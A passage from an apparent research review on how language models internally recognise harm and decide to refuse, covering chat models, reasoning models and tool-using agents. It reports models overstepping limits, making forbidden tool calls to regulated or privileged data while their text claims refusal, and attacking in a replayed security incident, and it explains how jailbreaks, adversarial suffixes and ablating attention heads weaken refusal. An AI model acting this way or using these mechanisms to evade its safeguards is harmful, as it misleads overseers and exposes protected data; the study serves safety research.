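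They also tried the direction that separates refused from answered outputs. Adding it produced a refusal in at most one of five cases, and Kwon likewise restored at most 7% of refusals with such a direction after a forced opening. Arditi's direction works far better, but it comes from harmful and harmless prompts, so it may contain much of the harm signal. Arditi and colleagues also selected it for its ability to cause refusals. Papers therefore use "refusal direction" to mean different things, and a state that accompanies refusal does not necessarily produce it.

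In ordinary chat models, too, the end of the prompt does not fully determine whether the model will refuse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven models refused when they always chose the highest-scoring token, then sampled replies at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens more common. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still refusals. But depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. The state at the end of a given prompt was the same for every sample, so it set the odds of refusal without fixing the outcome.

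### When the answer is a single letter

If the first token a model generates is its whole answer, as it can be on a multiple-choice question, a safety constraint has to take effect within the single forward pass that produces that token, because the decision can't build up over later ones.

Epifantsev and colleagues asked 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They followed the scores through the layers with a tuned lens, which is a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. They used the word that usually begins a refusal as the sign of one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this word opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies.

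| Model | Open question: refusal word builds up | Multiple choice: correct letter jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | layers 11–25 | layers 15–18 |
| Qwen3-8B | layers 16–35 | layers 22–25 |

In the multiple-choice format, the refusal word stayed near zero at every layer. The letter's path was the same for questions the model usually refused in the open format and for questions it never refused.

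In Llama, the refusal signal was already weak before the answer letter appeared. This doesn't quite fit the account by Epifantsev and colleagues, in which a fast route to the letter pre-empts a slower route to refusal. At layer 11, the cosine with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model mostly refused, and under 0.04 for the same questions with answer options. Harmless text scored about 0.03. In Qwen3-8B, the difference was small and noisy.

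The main cause was the instruction to reply with a letter only, not the options themselves. When Llama saw the options without this instruction, the refusal word still had a probability of about 0.5 on questions the model usually refused. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05 in all three wordings tested, whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message.

The causal evidence about the letter itself is weaker. In Llama, removing the ten heads let refusal recover slightly. These heads lie roughly in layers 24 to 31, well after the jump, so they probably strengthen a choice the model has already made. In Qwen3-8B, removing the corresponding heads did not bring refusal back.

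The researchers also removed the refusal direction during multiple-choice runs, and the letter's probability hardly changed. A refusal word already had a probability below 1%, so this result can't show whether refusal was still competing. As with forced openings, only the scores themselves could show whether the constraint was unused or outweighed.

In the earlier notation, the letter-only instruction seems to reduce c, the constraint's contribution, before the letter gains its lead. The forced openings in Kwon's experiments mainly raised g, the lead of the harmful continuation. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal would help with the multiple-choice failure only if the link still works under the letter-only instruction.

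### Models that settle early and models that can still reverse

Reblitz-Richardson looked for the point at which refusal settles in four models. The tests on three of them used matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. Copying part of the internal state from one run into the other added or removed harmful content at a chosen layer, and Reblitz-Richardson measured how far this moved the state just before the reply towards or away from refusal. The test on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, forced text into its reasoning instead.

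| Model | What changed refusal | When refusal settles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adding harm at layer 16 did, removing it there did not; removal worked below layer 15 | Before layer 16 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Removing harm at the layer where refusal draws on it | At that layer or later |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both adding and removing harm at that layer | At that layer or later |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning that argued for or against the request | Still reversible during the reasoning |

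Llama's asymmetry partly favours safety, because by layer 16 erasing the harmful content no longer undoes a refusal, while new evidence of harm can still strengthen one. The refusal settles before its wording does. In Epifantsev's open questions, the refusal word in the same model kept gaining probability until about layer 25.

In GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning that condemned a harmless request led to refusal in 7 of 7 cases, and reasoning that excused a harmful one led to compliance in 6 of 10, or 5 of 10 in a repeat. These numbers are small, and because the intervention changed the text rather than a layer, they concern change across tokens, not processing within one. A model that settles early within each token can still change course at a later one. Llama-3.1-8B can do both, and in Kim's experiments it changed course when it wrote harmful text and then refused.

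The models also differ in what information refusal depends on. As Reblitz-Richardson transplanted more of OLMo's information about right and wrong, the effect on its moral judgements rose to 66% of the full effect, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about 24%, roughly what the harm signal alone achieved. In Llama, the effects were nearly equal, at 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal.

That difference matters for anyone who removes refusal to see what depends on it. In Llama, removing refusal also lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo, removing refusal lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%. However, OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests in this set, so its place in the table is based on internal measurements, not behaviour. The four models also differ in size, training and design,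 so the comparison doesn't show why one settles earlier than another.

### Jailbreaks that may weaken recognition itself

In most of the cases so far, the harm signal was present but did not produce a refusal. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) propose in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that many jailbreaks instead succeed by weakening the signal. They tested 26 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on seven chat models.

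In Vicuna-13B, the similarity between the internal state and the harm direction rose steeply towards the end of a plain harmful request. The similarity at that point was lower with every type of successful jailbreak tested. Reductions were similar in the other models, though the reduction in MPT-7B was much smaller.

But a larger drop did not mean a more successful jailbreak. Requests for poems caused some of the largest drops but worked only about 30% of the time on Vicuna-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. On Qwen1.5-14B, a persona jailbreak lowered the signal much less but worked about 96% of the time.

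Ball and colleagues tested the account causally. They computed a jailbreak vector, the average change that one type of jailbreak makes to the model's internal state, and subtracted it while the model processed other jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. They then removed the harm component from the vector and repeated the test. The table shows how many of those jailbreaks still worked.

| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without its harm component |
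|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Llama-2-13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

In the first three models, much of the vector's effect came from the harm component. The rest of the vector still did better than a random vector, so jailbreaks share something besides the harm component. In MPT-7B, the harm component made almost no difference.

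Even the large effects don't establish that the jailbreaks succeeded by weakening the model's recognition of harm. Subtracting a vector that lowers the harm signal strengthens that signal, which can make a model refuse even an innocent request. The test shows that strengthening the signal can defeat a jailbreak, which would also be true if the original signal had been intact but outweighed.

The measure may also capture more than recognition of harm. Ball and colleagues validated their harm direction by showing that it causes refusals, but Zhao's harm and refusal directions both do that, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the request instead of reading only the last one, most models showed a smaller drop. Many jailbreaks also change how the instruction ends, which can shift the reading for reasons unrelated to harm.

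Chua and colleagues measured the two signals separately at the end of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, and three kinds of attack gave three different patterns:

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | present | suppressed |
| Automated rewriting of the request | suppressed | present |
| Hiding the request in code | suppressed | suppressed |

Weakened recognition therefore fits rewritten and encoded requests better than persona prompts. In the second row, the model complied even though a refusal signal was present before it began its reply. Either something outweighed that signal, or the direction measured something other than an intention to refuse. These readings are averages from successful attacks, with no removal test, so they can't show which explanation is right.

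Nonsense suffixes don't fit the account, for a simpler reason. The suffix comes after the request, so whatever the model recognised at the request's own tokens stays intact. The suffix can only affect whether later positions use that information.

In Qwen-1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was one suffix in one small model, but it means a low harm reading at the end of a prompt can have two causes. The wording may have disguised the harm, so that no position holds a clear reading of it. Or a suffix may have drawn attention away from the request, in which case a monitor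 that reads the model's internal states at the request could still detect the harm.

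## Reasoning models: harm noticed in the reasoning, refusal decided at the answer

When a model must answer with a single letter, a safety constraint has one forward pass in which to take effect. A reasoning model allows many more, because it writes a chain of thought, which can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, then a marker that closes the reasoning, and then the answer.

An ordinary chat model usually starts refusing or complying with its first word. A reasoning model could commit to either before it starts reasoning, at any sentence within the reasoning, or when it begins the answer. Each sentence of reasoning also becomes input to everything after it, so two runs on the same request can end differently because their reasoning differed.

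A model can notice harm while reasoning and still not refuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes replays of a security incident. Depending on the model, 40% to 99% of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

### How far the written reasoning fixes the outcome

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much a model's answer depends on which reasoning it happens to write. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, sampling five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models, scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table compares the average standard deviation of scores across all answers to a request with the average standard deviation across answers that share the same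 reasoning.

| Model | All answers to a request | Answers from the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first three are distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. GPT-OSS-20B learned partly through rewards, and its training included reasoning about safety policies.

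In GPT-OSS-20B, the answers vary very little once the reasoning is fixed. In the distilled models, about half of the variation remains, and some of the drop is an artefact of averaging standard deviations across groups. For example, if 24 answers are refusals and one fully complies, the standard deviation of all 25 is 0.196, but the average standard deviation within groups of five is only 0.08, even if the reasoning has no influence.

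Single requests give clearer evidence. R1-Distill-Llama-8B generated five chains of thought for a request about identity theft, with ten answers sampled from each. Two chains led to full compliance in all ten answers, and the other three led to refusal in all ten. This split would almost never occur by chance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the sentence that decided the outcome, using requests like this one. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model continue from each cut ten times. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it settled more gradually.

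Small changes to that first sentence greatly affected compliance. The average compliance score was 0.98 when the researchers forced an opening that treated the identity theft question as the model's own puzzle, and 0.00 when the opening described someone else asking it. The same two openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate the same larger model. Across the six requests with published results, every opening that described a person asking for the material scored 0.07 or less in the Llama model.

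Neither kind of opening expresses agreement or refusal. A sentence about someone asking may lead most naturally to an assessment of the request, and a sentence about working on a problem to a solution. That would be the same pressure to continue that makes forced openings effective. However, the researchers chose these requests because the reasoning had made such a difference to the model's responses, so the first sentence may matter much less for other requests.

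### Predictable before the reasoning starts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's eventual answer would be a refusal, using only its internal state at the first token of reasoning. The probes' AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95 in four models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. A classifier that saw only the first word did little better than chance, so the information was in the internal state and not in the text.

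Both results can be true because an AUC measures how well a probe ranks different requests against each other. Suppose a model nearly always refuses one request, nearly always answers another, and refuses a third half the time. A probe can rank the first two correctly before the reasoning begins, while the outcome of the third depends on what the model writes. Most requests seem to be like the first two. When Ri and colleagues switched reasoning off, the most common outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful.

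Reasoning didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

Both studies also found that the outcome often settles early. When Ri and colleagues kept only the first 20% of the reasoning and sampled eight final answers, the answers usually agreed with one another. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these switches had no detectable effect. The researchers sampled 100 answers from before and after each switch and found no statistically significant difference for 71% to 92% of them. Most of the other switches moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

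The written reasoning can therefore mislead anyone trying to predict the answer from it. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found that a linear probe on the model's internal states during reasoning was better at predicting the final answer's safety than people, strong language models and text classifiers that read the reasoning. The probe performed well even on early parts of the reasoning.

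### A refusal held in two places

The written reasoning can also protect a refusal against changes to the model's internal state. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused, then steered the model away from refusal while varying which reasoning it answered from.

| Reasoning before the answer | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
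|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Steering worked least well when the original reasoning stayed in place, presumably because the model kept using the arguments for refusing in it. The rewritten reasoning alone, with no steering during the answer, reversed almost half of the refusals (last row). In this model, neither the internal state at the end of the prompt nor the reasoning text fully determines whether the model refuses.

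### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a probe to follow what they call refusal intention from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. At each token, the probe turns the internal state h into a refusal score between 0 and 1:

score(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers fitted w and b on harmful AdvBench requests that the model had refused and harmless requests from a chat dataset that it had answered. They took each state from the last layer at the final token, after the marker that closes the reasoning. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

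In reasoning models with poor safety records, the score rose gradually and then stayed high for most of the reasoning, about as high as in better-aligned models from the same families. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, which belong to the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. Two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed this drop, and it was larger in their deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop, and in such models the score sometimes rose.

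Yin and colleagues call the drop the refusal cliff and attribute it to a small set of attention heads. They applied the probe separately to each head's output at the closing marker. Most heads had little effect on the score, but a few lowered it strongly. The distilled models originally gave harmful replies to 19% to 38% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Disabling the 3% of heads that lowered the score most reduced that rate to below 10%.

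This suggests that the constraint was still present at the end of the reasoning and that something outweighed it, much as forced words did in Kwon's experiments. But the study reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads and no refusal rate on harmless requests after the change. Disabling the heads might have made the models refuse more requests of every kind or answer less coherently. The researchers limited this test to 3% of heads because disabling many more could make the output collapse.

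Yin and colleagues also closed the reasoning early and made the model answer at once. The drop became smaller and the model refused more often. In the steering experiment, one of the same models instead complied more when it had no reasoning. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. The steering experiment used only requests that the model normally refused, so the reasoning it removed had probably supported refusal. Yin and colleagues also studied requests that the model went on to answer, where further reasoning probably led towards an answer.

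A training experiment gives some further support to the idea that these models already recognise harm. The researchers trained the two distilled models on the 700 safety examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Harmful replies on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from about 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other. Training on all the examples reduced them to 2.5% and 1%. It isn't clear how much selecting examples by drop contributed, because there was no comparison with 700 random examples.

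### Recognising harm and writing refusal

Weng and colleagues measured recognition of harm and refusal with two different instruments. For recognition, they trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, using what each attention or MLP part adds to the residual stream. For refusal, they defined a refusal evidence score:

RES(h) = ln Σ_{r∈R} exp(z_r(h)) − ln Σ_{c∈C} exp(z_c(h))

Here z_v(h) is the score a logit lens gives word v. R contains eight words typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and C contains eight typical of compliant answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". At the last layer, the measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the refusal words' total probability to the compliance words' total probability. If these totals are 90% and 1%, the measure is ln 90, or about 4.5.

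The refusal writing score of an attention or MLP part is the change in refusal evidence when the part's output is added. To isolate the response to harm, Weng and colleagues subtracted the average score for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding these differences over all layers gives the total contribution of attention or of the MLPs.

They applied these measures to 18 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In all 36 models, probes separated the requests better from attention's additions than from the MLPs', and the gap was largest in the early layers. Attention also made the requests easier to separate in the residual stream, while the MLPs' additions made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation.

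Instruction tuning strengthened refusal writing by the MLPs in all 18 pairs and by attention in 12, but it did not consistently make harm easier to read. The median share of the MLPs' positive writing from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

That shift to late layers is less certain than the increase. When the researchers gave both versions of six models the same plain text, without the chat format, refusal writing was still stronger in every instruction-tuned version, but the share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two. A logit lens can also miss evidence in early layers, where the states are not yet in a form the output layer can use.

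### Does one part feed the other?

To test whether the MLPs use the attention outputs, Weng and colleagues paired harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones. They inserted attention outputs from the harmful request into the run on the harmless one, at selected layers just before the answer. In a second version, they also put the original outputs back into selected MLPs, mostly at later layers. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests the model refused.

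| Model | Unchanged | Attention outputs inserted | MLP outputs also restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B, reasoning off | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-12B, reasoning on | 8 | 9 | 8 |

With reasoning off, inserting the attention outputs caused many refusals, and restoring the MLPs removed most of them. So in these two models, the MLPs carry much of attention's effect on refusal. Restoring randomly selected later MLPs also blocked part of the shift in refusal evidence, so the pathway isn't confined to a few special layers. The pathway is less clear in Qwen3.5-9B, where the insertion didn't change the number of refusals even with reasoning off.

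The insertion barely changed what the models did after they had reasoned. This fits the steering experiment on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Changing the internal state at one position leaves the written reasoning intact, and the model can still use the conclusion of that reasoning when it answers.

### Refusal writing at the start of the answer

The timing experiment used six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Weng and colleagues took measurements at the start of the model's turn, at the start of the reasoning, at three points during it, and at the position that outputs the first word of the answer.

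Harm remained readable at all six positions, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. The MLPs wrote refusal only weakly at all three points within the reasoning, and the strength did not build up from one point to the next. At the start of the answer, it jumped to a median of 16.76. With reasoning switched off, the median there was 13.94, so the jump does not depend on the model having reasoned first. With only six models, the difference between the two medians is too small to show that reasoning makes refusal stronger.

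These numbers are logarithms, so even modest differences represent large changes in odds. Leaving aside attention's contribution, a difference of 16.76 multiplies the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word by about 19 million compared with a harmless request. The odds for the first word can be extremely one-sided because models open their answers in quite predictable ways.

The jump doesn't depend on the exact words in the two lists. The researchers repeated the measurement in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with three other pairs of lists. In every case, refusal writing was 10.0 to 26.5 higher at the start of the answer than at its highest point during the reasoning. But all of the lists are meant to capture how a reply begins, and two of the pairs came from the first eight tokens of the models' own answers. None was designed to detect a decision that the model expresses in other words while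 it reasons.

### Why the two timelines differ

The two studies seem to disagree at two points. During the reasoning, Yin and colleagues found a high refusal score, while Weng and colleagues found little refusal writing. Just before the answer, Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score fell, while Weng and colleagues found that refusal writing jumped.

| Measure | What it compares | During the reasoning | Just before the answer |
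|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score (Yin and colleagues) | Refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones | High | Falls in models with poor safety records |
| Harm probe (Weng and colleagues) | Harmful requests with harmless ones | Readable, but weaker | Clearly readable |
| Refusal writing (Weng and colleagues) | Support for typical refusal and compliance words | Weak | Jumps |
| Outcome separation (Ri and colleagues) | Requests the model refuses with those it answers | Weaker than at either end | Strong |

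The results for the reasoning stage disagree largely because of what each instrument measures. The probe behind the refusal score was trained on data in which every refused request was harmful and every answered request was harmless, so it could have learned to detect harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harm and refusal separately. The probe was also trained only on states from the end of the reasoning. A high score in the middle may mean little more than that the model still represents the request as harmful, which is consistent with the results from Weng's harm probes.

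Refusal writing has the opposite weakness. It depends on which word is likely to come next, and in the middle of a sentence of reasoning that word is rarely "Sorry" or "Sure". If a model is certain to refuse once it has finished reasoning, but for now gives both lists of words a probability of 0.1%, the refusal evidence is zero. An undecided model would get the same result, so weak refusal writing can't show that the outcome is still open.

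Ri and colleagues measured how well refused requests could be told apart from answered ones, separately among harmful and harmless requests. This separation was high at the first token, dropped during the reasoning, and recovered towards the end. If the plateau mainly reflected a decision to refuse, the separation should have stayed high during the reasoning, so the drop supports reading the plateau as recognition of harm. This evidence is not conclusive, because the words in the middle of the reasoning vary more from run to run, which also lowers the measured separation. The study also included neither of the two DeepSeek-R1 distillations with a cliff.

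The disagreement about what happens just before the answer has a simpler explanation, since the studies looked at different models. All six models in Weng's timing experiment were from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Yin and colleagues found the cliff in models that often go on to comply, but little or no drop in Qwen3-Thinking. The refusal score should also predict the answer better at the end of the reasoning, where its training examples came from. Both instruments should show a fall there before compliance and a rise before refusal.

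A direct test would use both instruments on a model with a cliff, such as R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Researchers would train one probe on harmfulness and another on whether the model refuses, using only harmful requests for the second, some refused and some answered. They could then close the reasoning at several points and measure refusal evidence just before the first word of the answer. High evidence after a short stretch of reasoning, followed by a decline, would mean that the model would have refused if it had answered early and that further reasoning weakened the refusal. Low evidence at every point would mean that the plateau reflected only recognition of harm. The finding that early closing led to more refusals favours the first possibility, at least for some requests.

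### Written late, often settled early

The jump at the start of the answer shows where the model puts a refusal into words, but the model may have decided earlier. In the sampling tests, the outcome of most requests is fairly settled within the first fifth of the reasoning, and for some requests in distilled models, by the first sentence. In these cases the model commits well before refusal writing becomes strong.

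The constraint's contribution in between is still unclear. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from all four of their models and found more harmful compliance, so the models do use information along that direction. But like Arditi, they removed it everywhere at once, so the result can't show when the direction matters. The removal was also less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

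A refusal at the start of the answer can also come too late if the reasoning already contains the harmful details, as it often did in the attacks that Struppek and colleagues tested. Without a forced opening, the answer itself may be harmful too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined responses to 1,000 harmful prompts and found that when the reasoning became harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful.

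## Tool calls: refusing in words while making the call

Just as a reasoning model can refuse after writing the harmful details, an agent can refuse after it has acted. The agent produces text for the user and tool calls for software to execute, and a refusal in the text doesn't cancel a call.

### How a model makes a tool call

The software that runs an agent adds to the prompt a description of the model's role, a list of the available tools with their arguments, and a template for formatting a call. To use a tool, the model writes an opening marker, a function name, the arguments and a closing marker. The software then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues.

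A harmful tool call can take few tokens. In the patient-record query that Gupta and colleagues count as a violation, the only choices that mattered much for safety were opening the call and switching on the option for protected data. Claude 3.5 Haiku could start refusing after it finished a harmful sentence, but when a model finishes a tool call, the software is about to execute it.

The prompt can also make the model more likely to make a call. Gong and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B, where the first token of the reply shows whether the model is making a call. The average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutrally worded coding tasks and 0.004 for requests to discuss or explore the code. When the researchers removed the formatting template from the prompt, the model almost never made a call. When they kept the template but removed the role description and tool list, it nearly always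 made one, however they worded the request.

So for these tasks, calling the tool was the default, and wording that made the tool unnecessary suppressed the call. The requests were harmless, but the same default probably applies to harmful ones. If so, in the earlier notation, the call format would raise g, the lead of the harmful continuation, regardless of what the request's harmfulness contributes to c.

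### Refusals that come after the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) showed in *Mind the GAP* that a model can refuse in writing and still make the forbidden call in the same run. They tested six models at or near the frontier in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models had mock tools from six regulated fields, such as finance and law, and received requests for data they should not access. The researchers checked every call against fixed rules and used a pattern search to detect refusals in the final message.

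All six models sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their message. This still happened in 219 runs (about 5%) when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Among runs that contained a refusal, the share with a forbidden call varied widely between models. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

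Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the first message after all the tool calls had ended, so every refusal they counted came later than the call. Their scoring therefore can't support their description of the two as simultaneous. A model could have fetched the data, recognised the problem and then declined to pass the data on. In a third of the runs, the software also blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, so the model may have written "I cannot" in the final message just to report the block. The results do show that a test of the final text would miss many forbidden calls, but not whether a constraint was active when the model made them.

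Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found refusals much closer to the call. They gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a single tool for reading web pages, and asked each model to open a given page and use it for one of 296 harmful tasks. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. It did so after issuing the call but before receiving the page, so it wasn't reacting to the page's content. The share ranged from zero in Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls, to 46.6% in Mistral-Nemo-12B.

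Reading a page does little harm by itself, and a content moderator might have good reason to do it. The call matters here because, on average across the models, 74.5% of the responses after a call were harmful. But a model that doesn't call the tool hasn't necessarily refused. Mistral-7B called it for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, yet it gave a harmful answer from memory to another 59.5%.

Two transcripts from Gupta and colleagues show another way that a model's words and tool calls can conflict. In one, Gemma-3-27B wrote that it would not search privileged legal files without a documented need, but the log for the same turn contains a call for that search, with access to privileged files switched on. The model had offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool, so it may have written the call as an example that the software then treated as real. An agent's software would normally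 execute the call either way, because it responds to the call's format and ignores the surrounding disclaimer.

### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 384 sets of matched harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set contained a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules, one for each tool, to decide whether a call was unsafe. One kind of rule, for example, checked for a missing or fake approval. On harmless requests with tools, the rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs, depending on the model.

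Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

The table compares it with the rate of unsafe calls on requests the model did not refuse in chat, a rate calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
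|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The third column would be zero if refusal carried over completely from chat to tools, and about equal to the fourth if it didn't carry over at all. Every model falls in between. In Llama, a refusal in chat halved the chance of an unsafe call on the matched request, but in Qwen3-14B it made little difference.

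Command R has the lowest divergence mainly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the calls on harmful requests were unsafe. The larger models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested also differed mostly in how often they used tools, and much less in how safely they used them. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24%.

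Added pressure raised conditioned divergence to 66% in Qwen3-14B and 35% in Mistral-7B, but did not raise it in the other three models. A system prompt with explicit safety reminders lowered conditioned divergence in every model. In Gemma, it fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3%, but in Qwen3-14B it fell only from 63% to 39%.

The gap could come from the wording as well as from the tools, because the versions with tools ask for specific ones by name and the chat versions never mention tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful request fixed and changed only the text around it, adding the parts of an agent's prompt step by step in tests of eight open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters.

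| Condition | Change in refusal rate from plain chat, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| System prompt for an agent, no tools | −2 to +8 |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to answer in prose | −6 to −39 |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to make the call | −16 to −84 |

All eight models refused less often once the harmful tool was visible, even before any instruction to use it. The size of this drop is uncertain because the scoring method changed at the same point. Another model judged the text in the conditions without tools, while software checked whether the reply contained the harmful call in the conditions with tools.

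### A weaker signal before the call

Models still seem to represent harm internally when tools are available. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted a harm direction on chat prompts and tested it on prompts with tools, then did the reverse. In both cases, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.94. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports that the internal state just before a call also separates unauthorised from authorised actions, with an AUC of 0.94 in the open models tested. Monitors that read the agent's text do about as well at that point, though.

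The push towards refusal does seem to change with tools. Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless chat prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues did. They measured it at the last prompt token, called the decision token, from which the model chooses the first word or marker of its reply. The reading was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and unchanged in Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, prompts with a lower reading were more likely to lead to an unsafe call (AUC 0.76 to 0.86).

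Like Arditi's, this direction may partly measure whether the model recognizes harm. It predicts unsafe calls, but this isn't evidence that it causes them, because a prompt that openly names a tool could both lower the reading and make a call more likely.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared how models responded in chat and with tools to requests with equal harm readings. In chat, most models refused nearly all the harmful requests, including those with low readings. With tools, they refused only when the reading passed a much higher threshold. The researchers conclude that tools change how recognising harm leads a model to refuse.

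A higher g alone could produce the same pattern by moving the threshold without changing c, the constraint's contribution. Suppose c is 3 for a mildly harmful request and 7 for a severe one, and the chance of refusal is 1 / (1 + e^(g − c)), as before. With g = 0 in chat, the model refuses the mild request 95% of the time and the severe one 99.9%. If tools raise g to 5, those rates fall to 12% and 88%.

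This would also explain why refusals with tools were more fragile, since a refusal with a small margin should be easier to overturn. Rodríguez and colleagues found that weaker interventions and smaller changes to the prompt were enough to break these refusals in most of the models where they could make the comparison. But the lower readings in four of Gupta's models suggest that c falls as well, at least in those models.

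### Restoring the signal mostly removes the call

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the weaker signal causes unsafe calls. For prompts with tools, they replaced the component of the model's internal state along the refusal direction with its value from the matched chat prompt, and left the rest of the state unchanged. The table shows what happened to the calls that had been unsafe before this change.

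| Model | Unsafe calls that stopped being unsafe | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

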